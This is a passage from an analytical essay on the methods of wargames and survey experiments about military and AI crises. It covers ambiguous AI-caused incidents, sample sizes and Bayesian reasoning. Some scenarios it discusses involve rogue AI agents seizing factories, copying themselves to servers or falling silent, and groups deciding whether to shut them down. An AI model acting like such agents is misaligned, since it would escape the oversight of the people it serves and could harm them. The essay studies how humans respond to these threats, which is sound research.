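| Military recovery of wreckage or remains | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Weakening the rival's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wish to punish | 0 | 2 |

He tests two explanations. In the instrumental one, people retaliate to prevent future harm by weakening the rival, deterring another attack or protecting a reputation for firmness, and losing a cheap machine gives them less reason to do so. In the emotional one, they retaliate because they are angry about harm already done, and anger makes them more willing to take risks.

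Both explanations get some support. Only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces or punish it, while players on the drone teams joked about the absence of bodies. But fear of escalation was nearly universal, even though the theory predicted less of it after a fatal attack. The drone teams also worried about looking weak roughly as often as the other teams. Several drone teams thought that ignoring the attack would invite another, perhaps on a crewed plane, so they chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a fighter escort for later flights or a show of force.

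The instrumental evidence is weaker than the clear split suggests. A team that has decided to bomb air defences will naturally talk about weakening them, so the talk may describe the choice rather than explain it. Lin-Greenberg himself says it is difficult to work out how much each factor contributed.

Counting teams also hides disagreement within them. On one team that had lost a crew, a cyber operations officer argued repeatedly for positioning forces first and using weapons only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. An Army officer wanted to hit a whole company of missile sites. The team overruled the cyber officer but chose to attack only one site, from friendly airspace. It counts as one of the three teams that chose strikes, but its recommendation was a compromise. Seven teams is also a small sample, although a split this clean is unlikely to be chance.

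A more basic problem is that four people died in one version and nobody died in the other, so the games alone can't show whether players responded differently because the aircraft was a drone or because nobody had died. To check, Lin-Greenberg ran a survey experiment with 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Some read about the loss of a drone and others about the loss of a crewed plane whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone, even compared with cases where the pilot survived, so deaths don't explain the whole difference. But the attacker had still fired on a person in those cases, and the officers may have been responding to that.

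Restraint of this kind may make attacks on drones more likely. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft, presumably because they expected less retaliation. Players also seem to know that a machine carries less political weight. In a separate scenario reported by Military Times, Lin-Greenberg asked teams to plan a show of force and choose between a crewed bomber and a similar uncrewed one. Some chose the crewed bomber to show that they had something to lose, and many asked to send both.

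These results apply only partly to ambiguous AI incidents. A person flies a Predator remotely, and everyone in the games knew who had fired the missile. The games also involved an attack on a machine, whereas in an AI incident the machine is usually a suspected cause of the harm. Officers who respond mildly to the loss of a machine might respond very differently to deaths that a machine has caused.

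### An AI weapon that kills fishermen

In the Stanford game about a crisis between the United States and China, an AI weapon system causes the deaths. The latest version of *Human vs. Machine* covers 214 players in 48 teams, about twice as many as an earlier version. They play deputy cabinet officials advising the president while Chinese maritime militia in small vessels crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The fleet's new AI-enabled defence system can select targets and fire, either by itself or with a person making the final decision. The president's priorities, in order, are protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation.

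Before making their recommendation, some teams learned that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, and others that the figure was 95 to 99 per cent. The organisers separately varied the crew's training. Some crews had basic, mostly computer-based instruction, while others had trained thoroughly and had tested the system under stress.

Neither feature had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices. This is surprising, because a system at the bottom of the lower range gets three threats in ten wrong, compared with one in a hundred for a system at the top of the higher range. Players may have already decided how far to trust such a weapon, or they may have cared more about the standoff than the equipment. The effect may also have been too small to find. If the organisers split the teams evenly, there were about 24 in each group, and the study would usually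 have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in how often teams picked an option. The paper's table of results lists only "effect" or "no effect", so readers can't tell from it how large a difference the data could exclude.

In the second move, the president has authorised the weapon regardless of the players' advice. After three days, a destroyer in the AI-enabled network opens fire on militia vessels and kills a significant number of people, whom the Chinese public treats as heroes. According to the paper, the organisers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, but the printed script does not mention a malfunction. Either way, all the teams received the same account, so the game can't show whether they would have responded differently if a sailor had given the order to fire.

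The organisers varied China's posture instead, and this did affect the response. In one version, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and Beijing moves to control the island's airspace. In the other, China condemns the shooting and announces military exercises but calls for calm, and its vessels withdraw from around the American ships. Because the two versions differ in both China's actions and its apparent intentions, the result does not isolate the effect of intent. Teams also had little reason to doubt China's intent, since the intelligence is fairly explicit in both versions.

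Some of the variation came from differences between the teams. Teams that chose aggressive options before the shooting chose aggressive options again afterwards 94 per cent of the time, while teams that had chosen de-escalatory options switched to aggressive ones 65 per cent of the time. Both figures are high partly because the paper defines aggression broadly enough to include gathering foreign intelligence. The gap still suggests that a team's inclination before an accident may help predict what it does next.

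In this scenario, the American players own the weapon and are responding to the consequences of their own accident. The people facing an ambiguous incident are in Beijing, and no team played them. They would have to decide whether the Americans had ordered the shooting and were now blaming the software.

### Doubt about a rival's AI

One experiment directly varied what players knew about a rival's AI capabilities, though not their doubt about the cause of an incident. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how the organisers randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups played Green State, which had to defend an ally against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. One group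 knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other was told they were unknown. Whatever the players did, Purple followed a script that escalated from a diplomatic crisis to limited missile strikes and then to conventional attacks across the region.

The groups' choices were similar for most of the game. In the first round, there was no statistically significant difference in the mix or overall severity of the diplomatic, economic and military measures they chose. In that round, 60 per cent of the choices in the "unknown" group fell at a middle level of pressure, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. CSIS interprets this as probing, with players pushing a little to find out what the rival could do. Players in the "unknown" group also looked harder for diplomatic contact, because they worried that an algorithm on the other side might misread them.

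The study's only statistically significant difference came in the third round, when Purple had struck Green's own territory. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out of the conflict. Players who did not know responded more forcefully, though without using nuclear weapons, and some argued that escalating now would prevent something worse.

There are several reasons to doubt this striking result. CSIS describes six statistical comparisons between the groups. Even if doubt about AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one "significant" difference about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The players also discussed each round together, so by Lin-Greenberg's standard the sample is the handful of rooms they sat in rather than the 29 people. And the group that knew about Purple's AI also learned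 that the two sides were evenly matched, which could explain its restraint instead.

The CSIS finding is still worth testing again with more groups. Players who lacked information first looked for ways to talk and to gather intelligence, and became more forceful only once they believed they were at war. If that pattern is real, whether doubt makes people cautious or aggressive depends on how far the crisis has already gone.

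### Cyberattacks with an uncertain author

Research on cyber incidents is older and larger, and some of it varies doubt about the culprit, but most wargames have varied other factors. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports that in Schneider's early work on games at the Naval War College, officers were cautious about using cyber weapons because they feared retaliation. As Lin-Greenberg notes, the conditions changed from round to round, so it is hard to attribute the officers' caution to any one of them.

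The International Crisis Wargame, Schneider's later and much larger project, randomly assigned teams to four versions of a crisis between two equally strong nuclear states. Teams had an exploit (a way into the enemy's nuclear command system), a vulnerability in their own system, both, or neither. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) compared three predictions in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Doubt about whether its own weapons still work might frighten a state into firing first, or it might make everybody careful. Alternatively, the danger might come from certainty, because a state with a secret way into the enemy's system could become too confident.

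The results were closest to the third prediction. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams with an exploit took the greatest risks, including attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. But vulnerability did encourage teams to let lower-level commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing control of its weapons may therefore hand more decisions to machines and make an accident more likely.

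The experiment is stronger evidence that exploits cause aggression than that overconfidence explains why. Schneider and colleagues built uncertainty into the exploit and the vulnerability, but did not vary how certain teams were about the same weakness. They assessed confidence from what groups and individuals wrote and said. Overconfidence is a plausible reading of that material, but they randomly assigned which teams had an exploit, not which teams were confident.

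Survey experiments can vary the level of certainty by changing one sentence. They lack a wargame's discussion among players and the pressure of a shared decision, but they collect many more answers. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes how Ryan Shandler's team surveyed 2,025 people about imagined cyberattacks on the United States. In a typical question, intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China was behind one attack and 40 per cent certain that the United Kingdom was behind another, and respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Support for retaliation fell as the stated certainty fell.

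In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied how certain the attribution was and when it came. They argue that these two features, which they call covertness, affect public support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage it does. A three-month investigation may therefore change the response even if it identifies the attacker with certainty. Most wargames can't test this because they last an afternoon and usually reveal the attacker at a set time.

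Support for retaliation was lower when people were less certain who was responsible. This agrees with the report of cyber games in which players responded more tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. Someone calmly weighing the odds would also become less willing to strike, because retaliation would hit the right country seven times in ten at 70 per cent certainty, but would more often hit the wrong one at 40 per cent. The lower support therefore does not show that doubt clouds people's judgement.

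In their newer study, Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from uncertainty, because an attacker can deny something that everybody knows it did, and the denial may still affect how the victim responds. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, about an attack in Somalia whose casualties included four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents backed by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor. Cadets escalated after 40.7 per cent of the cyberattacks and 5.0 per cent of the armed ones. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense.

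The first half of that conclusion depends heavily on how Sukin and Hedgecock count escalation. If every cadet wanted to bomb the insurgents whatever happened, the study would count this as escalation after a cyberattack, because it moves from computers to physical force, but as proportional after an armed attack. The measured escalation rate would be 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the second, even though the cadets wanted the same thing in both. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that there is less room to escalate after a more serious attack, and compare their figures with what random answers would produce. For a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents, random choice would give 43 per cent escalation, and the cadets' rate was 54 per cent. The comparison shows that the cadets were not choosing at random, but it does not rule out that they preferred the same response whatever the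 attack.

When the Iranian army was responsible for the attack, 27 per cent of cadets favoured a physical attack on Iran, compared with 7 per cent when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran. Most cadets in the second group nevertheless thought those ties were strong. Cadets who read about insurgents with no stated sponsor often suspected that a state was involved, but only 8 per cent wanted to retaliate against it. Acting through an intermediary seems to protect a government from retaliation even when people suspect its involvement.

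An AI system might provide the same protection. Sukin and Hedgecock mention the concern that states could use military AI to shift blame for aggression, but their experiment does not include such a case. Unlike a militia, a software agent may leave nobody to hit except the state that deployed it.

### Doubt about an AI's role

Recent experiments on military AI and its mistakes have mostly studied public opinion of the weapons. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how much autonomy the machine had. Among other things, they measured how much respondents blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. The study comes close to varying an AI's role in an accident, but it concerns blame within the country that made the mistake, not how the victims' government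 would respond.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues told some respondents about the risk that autonomous weapons would misidentify targets, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Respondents were asked whether to use the weapons at all, before any accident had happened.

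None of these studies varied how much reason participants had to doubt whether an AI had caused an incident. Lin-Greenberg varied whether the victim was a machine, the Stanford team varied how reliable a weapon was, CSIS varied knowledge of a rival's capabilities, and the cyber surveys varied certainty about a human culprit. The proposed tabletop on AI-enabled influence campaigns would not vary this doubt either, because it gives everyone the same ambiguous trigger and varies how they analyse it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on how AI influences people making hard decisions. An experiment on ambiguity could start from the game Stanford has already built.

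Suppose teams play the Chinese leadership after the American destroyer has fired on the militia. Some teams learn that an American officer gave the order, others that the AI malfunctioned, and the rest that investigators consider the two explanations equally likely. The deaths, the ships and the American statement are the same in each version.

The third set is informative only alongside the other two. Suppose that 80 per cent of teams recommend a military response to an order and 20 per cent to a malfunction. If teams in doubt consider the two equally likely and simply weigh them, about half should recommend a military response (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent). A figure of 30 per cent would suggest that doubt itself restrains people, and 70 per cent that they treat a doubtful attack as a deliberate one. All three figures are below 80 per cent, so researchers who compared only the order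 with the uncertain case might conclude each time that ambiguity had a calming effect of its own, although only the 30 per cent figure would support that.

Organisers would also need to know whether players believed what they were told. A team playing Beijing may well suspect that the "malfunction" is a cover story, and would then be facing an ambiguous incident despite its briefing. To help find out, organisers could ask each player privately, before the discussion starts, how likely it is that someone ordered the action. The question might make some players suspicious, so organisers could ask half of the teams only after they had made their decision.

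## How many runs does a conclusion need?

The number of runs an exercise needs depends on what its organisers want to claim. A single run can show that a response is possible. Showing that the response is usual, or that doubt about the cause makes it more common, takes more runs, sometimes many more than anyone has held. For example, the proposed experiment with teams playing the Chinese leadership has to distinguish a result of 30 per cent of teams from one of 50 or 70 per cent, and a handful of teams is too few for that.

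### People, teams and runs

Lin-Greenberg counts teams instead of players, but other units of analysis are possible. Reddie, in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, lists the game, the player within a game and the player within a round. One game with three players and five rounds could therefore count as one, three or fifteen observations.

A team's joint decision counts as one observation, however many players are on the team. Private answers, such as a survey that players fill in after the discussion, provide somewhat more information. Statisticians adjust for teammates' influence on one another with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of players per team and ρ (rho) is the correlation between teammates' answers. ρ is 0 if teammates' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers, and 1 if teammates always give the same answer. Dividing the number of players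 by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide as much information.

The first version of *Human vs. Machine*, the Stanford game, had 107 players in 21 teams, or about 5.1 per team. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4.1 × 0.5 ≈ 3.05, and the 107 players count as about 35 independent people. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the table also gives the results for other values:

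| Exercise | Players | Groups | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford game, first version | 107 | 21 | 59 | 35 | 21 |
| International Crisis Wargame | 580 | 115 | 321 | 192 | 115 |
| Robot Insurgency | 50 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 4 |

Adding people to a group provides little extra evidence. If the correlation between members' responses (ρ) is 0.5, a group of any size provides no more evidence than two independent people (1/ρ). Fifty volunteers in ten groups of five would provide as much evidence as about 17 independent people, while RAND's fifty players in four groups provided as much as about seven. But Smith and colleagues wanted at least ten players from varied professions in each run, and a group of five would have been less like the committee that advises the president.

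### What four out of four means

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players sought to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected. Four runs are too few to show that almost any group would do so. If a share p of all such groups would seek a shutdown, the chance that four in a row do so is p⁴, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. So even if only 47 per cent of groups would seek a shutdown, all four groups would still do so about one time in twenty.

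Four unanimous runs are not quite enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that most groups would respond in the same way. Five are enough, because the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the share of groups that would do so is then 55 per cent. To claim that at least 80 per cent of groups would respond in the same way, organisers need 14 unanimous runs, and for 90 per cent they need 29.

The same calculation applies to responses that nobody chose. If no group in four runs had recommended attacking China, the true share of groups that would do so could still be as high as 53 per cent. In the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, Schneider and colleagues found that none of the 115 teams launched a nuclear attack. The upper bound there is 1 − 0.05^(1/115), or about 2.6 per cent, which is low enough for most purposes but perhaps not for nuclear war. The rare, disastrous responses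 that matter most to a government are also the hardest to rule out by repeating a game.

### Comparing two versions

A clear split between two versions of a game can be informative even with few teams. In Lin-Greenberg's drone games, all three teams that lost a crew chose strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the same three teams would have chosen strikes in either version. Random assignment would then have put exactly those three in the crewed version with probability 1/35, or about 0.03, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven.

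That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with seven teams only a perfect split can get below it. If the cyber officer who wanted to wait before striking had persuaded his team, two of the three teams in one group would have struck and none of the four in the other, and the probability would have been 3/21, or 0.14. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because three out of three is compatible with a true strike rate as low as 37 per cent.

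Most effects will be less absolute. Suppose that 80 per cent of teams would shut down an AI system if they knew it had caused an incident, but only 40 per cent would do so if they were unsure. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula for the number of teams in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

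where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.8 and 0.4, this gives (1.36 + 0.53)² / 0.16 ≈ 22.3, so each group needs 23 teams, and the experiment needs 46. An exact test like the one used for the drone games would require a few more.

In RAND's format, 46 runs would take nearly 600 players and, at the early pace of the "Day After" series, most of a year. With four runs of each version, an exact test could detect a difference only if all four groups chose a shutdown in one version and none did in the other. Even if the true shutdown rate fell from 80 per cent in one version to 40 per cent in the other, this would happen only about one time in twenty (0.8⁴ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.05). A study of that size that found no difference would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether doubt affects the decision.

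Smaller effects require many more teams. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent takes 82 teams for each version, or 164 in all, and the whole International Crisis Wargame had 115.

### When a run is not a repetition

These calculations assume that every run is an independent draw from the same process, which is rarely quite true. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This was a sensible way to explore the problem, but it meant that the fourth group played a slightly different exercise from the first.

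The players changed more between runs than the scenario did. Twelve of the 14 people in the first run were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. If the two groups had disagreed, nobody could have told whether the cause was the edits to the scenario, the players' backgrounds or chance. Agreement between such different groups is more persuasive than agreement between similar ones, as long as the edits did not steer later groups towards what earlier groups had said.

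The staff also change with experience. A facilitator who has watched three groups struggle with the same question will probably answer it sooner for the fourth. Players may also know what is coming, because they have played before or heard about the exercise from a colleague. Smith and colleagues recruited some players on the recommendation of people they had already invited. This is a practical way to reach busy officials, but it makes the groups less independent, because people who recommend one another may have similar views.

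Some practitioners would see changing the game between runs as the point of a series. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, recommends sequences of wargames, alongside other kinds of analysis, to help institutions learn. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, argues that changes between the games in a series often prevent meaningful comparison. Both are right, one about learning and the other about comparison, and organisers can serve both purposes by running games in batches. They could play one version ten times without changing it, revise it, and then play the new version ten times, reporting the results of each batch separately.

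### One scenario or many

Repeating one scenario may give a very precise estimate of what people do in it, but that estimate may still be a poor guide to other incidents. The International Crisis Wargame included two scenarios of different intensity. In the first, a neighbouring state stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, 33 per cent of teams put their own nuclear forces on alert, compared with 81 per cent in the second.

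With 115 teams, the sampling error on the first figure is about 9 percentage points either way. In the second scenario, the figure changed by 48 points. More runs of the first scenario alone would have reduced the sampling error without showing how much the result depended on the crisis. Most teams played both scenarios, always in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the change, but an invasion is a more likely reason to raise an alert.

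Suppose organisers can hold 40 runs and want to know how often groups would shut down a suspect AI system across many kinds of incident. The shutdown rate averages 50 per cent across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If they play one scenario 40 times, their estimate of the average will have a standard error of about 21 points, nearly all of it from their choice of scenario. If they play ten scenarios four times each, the error falls to about 10 points, but they will learn very little about any one scenario.

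This arithmetic assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of possible incidents, but nobody has a list to sample from. RAND's scenarios, for instance, are meant to be acute crises, so a false alarm that ends without a crisis would never appear among them. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not correct that omission.

To find out whether doubt about the cause changes the response, organisers need to repeat runs and vary the scenario. They could write scenarios about a hospital incident, a power failure and a cyberattack, each in two versions, one with a known cause and one with an unclear cause. If doubt makes groups hesitate in all three, the result is much more likely to hold for a fourth incident than a result from one scenario. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across scenarios, but so far only in the issues and capabilities that players raise.

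### SIGNAL: hundreds of identical games

One way to get many more runs is to use a game that needs no facilitator. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that three people can play online in about an hour, compared with four hours for the board version. The players run the fictional countries Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds, and compete to build infrastructure, control resources and keep their territory. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons.

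In each round, players first place tokens on the map to show where they might act, and lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether the action is nuclear, conventional or building, but not the specific action. Players can threaten, bargain and bluff by chat. They then take turns playing their cards, and the outcomes are determined by fixed rules with stated probabilities instead of by a referee. The software records every move and message.

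By December 2019, the team had usable data from 447 online games and 32 board games. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used 425 games to test whether smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Converted into percentages, the published estimates show that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games in both conditions.

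Even with 425 games, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 9, so a modest change in either direction is still possible.

Reddie and Goldblum also analysed the 850 nuclear-armed players separately. The estimated effect on nuclear use is 0.021 in log odds whether the unit is the game or the player, but the standard error is 0.218 by game and 0.154 by player. The second is smaller by a factor of √2, as it would be if each game had been entered twice. In the design effect, m is 2 and ρ is 1, so the 850 players provide only as much information as 425 independent ones. The choice of unit didn't change the conclusion here, because neither analysis found an effect. With the same standard errors and an estimate of 0.35, however, the result would have been statistically significant by player but not by game.

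Running more games would not correct a flaw they all share. Players knew that the fifth round was the last, so they could attack then without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, the estimated increase in the odds of nuclear use went from 2 to 24 per cent, though it was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In their survey of 208 people, which asked a similar question, about 64 per cent of those with the additional weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with 33 per cent of those without. The results of the two methods differ by far more than the sampling error, and repeating either one would not show which is closer to how governments behave.

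SIGNAL has other limits as a model for studying ambiguous incidents. Its 425 games had 1,275 places for players, but Letchford and colleagues designed it so that people could play more than once, so it may have had fewer than 1,275 different players. Many came from the general public, and whether they behave like officials is disputed. A similar game could measure how often people retaliate after an unattributed attack, but because fixed rules restrict what players can do, it could not reveal a response that its designers had left off the cards unless players worked it out in the chat.

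### Intelligence Rising: 43 games, three memories

Intelligence Rising takes nearly the opposite approach. It is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. It usually has 8 to 12 players, divided into teams that run governments and technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to spend its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. The facilitator decides what happens.

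*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, each listed the patterns they remembered, then sorted the lists together with help from a colleague who had not run any games. They identified twelve recurring patterns. For example, teams usually formed blocs along national lines, companies stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and races between blocs often ended in military action by the losing side.

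The 43 games are not 43 independent observations of these patterns. The facilitators filled in records for only 17, so much of the evidence is three people's recollections, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The facilitators also exchanged lessons and made small changes to the rules as they went along. Most importantly, a facilitator who believes races are dangerous also decides how the races in the game turn out. If games with the same facilitator have a correlation of only 0.2, the design effect is about 3.7, and the 43 games give about as much information as 12 independent ones. The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses.

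Better records would have helped and taken little effort. The form asked facilitators to rate how prominent eleven themes were in each game, including military threats, espionage and agreements between states. The 17 completed forms are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, but a count from them would at least show readers whether "often" meant nine games or sixteen.

### Ideas and frequencies

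Many practitioners would say that counting runs misses the purpose of their games. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to use wargames to learn rather than to prove things, because context, personality and experience vary too much for a game to be validated the way a model is.

The objection succeeds when the result is an idea, such as a gap in the law, because officials can check it for themselves however few groups noticed it. More runs still help to find such ideas. If a problem comes up in one group out of ten, four runs have only a 34 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9⁴), and 22 runs are needed for a 90 per cent chance. New scenarios and unusual players may reveal more than exact repeats would, so organisers looking for ideas have good reason to change the game each time.

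Claims about what players "usually", "generally" or "consistently" do are claims about frequency, so they need to be backed by counts, even when the game is described as exploratory. A game whose results are counted can still be interesting. The European Leadership Network compares experimental wargames to chess, which has strict rules but leaves plenty of room for invention.

Smith and colleagues largely accept the distinction. They intend to judge which policies are best only after "a sufficiently large number of runs" of a scenario, but do not say how many that is. They may offer groups rapid attribution in future runs. If this raised the share of groups choosing a shutdown from 40 to 80 per cent, they would need about 23 runs with it and 23 without to detect the difference, all using the same version of the scenario.

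## How can the exercise itself produce the response?

Holding 46 runs instead of four would reduce sampling error, but all 46 groups would still know that RAND had invited them to an exercise about an AI crisis. The invitation, the scenario, the staff and the sponsor can all influence what players do, and repeating the exercise does not remove that influence. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists dozens of ways professional military games fail, but it barely covers the problem most specific to ambiguous incidents, which is that players know an incident is coming.

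### Players expect an incident

If an AI agent stops writing to its activity log, an engineer who notices will normally suspect a software fault, but a player who reads about it in an exercise on AI crises will suspect something worse. The player has good reason to, because organisers rarely build such exercises around software faults.

Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters. It multiplies the odds of an explanation before the evidence arrives by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under that explanation than under the alternative. Suppose a silent log is five times likelier if the agent has gone rogue than if it has a fault. If 1 per cent of such alarms involve a rogue agent and the rest involve a fault, the odds of a rogue agent rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 per cent. For a player who starts out thinking the two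 explanations equally likely, the odds become 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent.

| Belief in a rogue agent before the evidence | Belief after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 83% |

The engineer would probably keep investigating, while the player might disconnect the data centre. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so recruiting players with more expertise would not remove the difference. To become as confident as the player, the engineer would need evidence that is 495 times as likely if a rogue agent were the cause as if a fault were.

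The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of real alarms involve a rogue agent. If the true share were 25 per cent, the player would be overconfident by about 21 percentage points instead of 79.

The name of RAND's series, "Day After AGI", hints that AI is the cause, and so does the published synopsis of Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, when the cause is supposed to be open, Smith and colleagues have the government considering shutdowns "to contain AI agents". Players still took China and terrorists seriously as suspects, so the hints did not settle the question. But the exercise can't show how many players would have thought of a rogue agent without prompting.

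One remedy is to include runs in which the alarm is false, for example because a sensor is faulty. These runs would also show how often groups overreact. If 80 per cent of groups disconnect a data centre when an agent has gone rogue, but 70 per cent also do so when a sensor is faulty, they are mostly responding to being in an exercise rather than recognising the danger. None of the published AI exercises described so far reports such a run, and all four runs of Robot Insurgency contained a real attack.

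Organisers have an understandable reason to avoid false alarms, because a senior official who gives up an afternoon for an incident that turns out to be a broken sensor may not come back. False alarms can also bore players during the game, and Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players stir up trouble or stop playing their roles. A session with four short alarms, only one or two of them serious, would waste less time than a whole exercise about a single false alarm.

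Another remedy is to draw the hidden cause at random from a list shown to the players, such as a fault, a criminal, a foreign state and a rogue agent. Each of these four causes starts with a probability of 25 per cent. If the evidence is five times more likely under a rogue agent than under each of the others, players should end up putting the probability of a rogue agent at 63 per cent. That is still far above 5 per cent, but the organisers would at least know what starting probability they had given players. The French cybersecurity agency's exercise for the Paris summit hid two kinds of attacker, but in a fixed order. Drawing the cause at random from a known list is still only a proposal for AI exercises.

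Organisers could also keep the scenario unchanged and ask each player privately, before and after they see the evidence, how likely a rogue agent is. Someone who moves from 50 to 83 per cent has treated the evidence as about five times as likely with a rogue agent as without one, and so has someone who moves from 1 to 5 per cent. That ratio might carry over to a real incident even though the final belief would not. However, the questions could draw attention to rogue agents, and few people revise their beliefs as precisely as Bayes' rule requires.

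### The alarm has already gone off

Exercises usually begin after somebody has noticed the incident and decided that it matters. In a real company, an engineer might have to spot the silent log, a manager might have to believe the engineer, and an executive might have to call the government. If each acts on 70% of the genuine warnings they receive, only about a third reach the government (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). An exercise for ministers can study only the warnings that reach them. The most common response to an ambiguous incident may be to do nothing, which would happen before the exercise starts.

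The warnings that do get through are probably the least ambiguous ones. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, so although the attacker's identity is unclear, no player could reasonably treat the attack as a glitch that needs no response. The Institute for Security and Technology began its simulation with a more ambiguous event, unconfirmed intelligence about a possible loss of control. To study how people dismiss warnings, organisers would have to start even earlier, by giving operations staff a stream of routine reports and seeing whether anyone notices the one that matters.

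The uncertainty about the cause also ends on schedule. In Robot Insurgency, players learn the answer roughly halfway through a two-hour session. A player who expects this can be patient, but officials in a real incident might never learn the cause. Designers could therefore end some runs without revealing it, which would frustrate players but be closer to what officials might face.

The reveal also affects how players remember their earlier views. RAND's facilitator asks players to reassess their first-turn advice after they have learned that AI agents were responsible, and people who know the answer tend to overestimate how strongly they suspected it beforehand. The easiest remedy is probably to have players record a recommendation, and preferably a probability for each suspect, before they learn more. The Stanford team recorded its players' choices before the AI weapon killed the fishermen,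 so it could compare each team's position before and after.

### What the authors put into the scenario

Smith and colleagues "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because people often describe it as very large, though it is unclear what form it would take. This is a sensible way to prepare for a disaster, but it limits what the results show. Players who wanted to attack agents that were taking over factories might have responded quite differently to an agent that had copied itself to a server and then remained idle.

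RAND's format can also give players good reason to expect more attacks, because the situation usually gets worse in the second turn and they may know or guess this. The groups' worry about further attacks may have come partly from the deaths in Los Angeles and partly from familiarity with how exercises work. To separate the two causes, organisers could write several second turns, including one in which the danger passes, tell players that any of them might follow, and draw one at random.

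An outsider could also check the scenario before anyone plays it. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, recommend an independent board with the power to review a game's assumptions, scenario, adjudication and analysis. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the Robot Insurgency report. Reviewing a report can catch an overstated conclusion, but it comes too late to change the scenario.

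A game's designers also write the options that the players' fictional staff present. The first-turn synopsis of Robot Insurgency, for example, mentions shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states. A written option seems feasible because somebody has apparently checked it, while a player who wants to wait twelve hours has to come up with that idea and defend it alone. Weuve and colleagues consider it a fault when a scenario leaves out realistic options, unless the game's purpose requires it. They accept that a game meant to test military options may leave out diplomacy, even if diplomacy would come first in reality.

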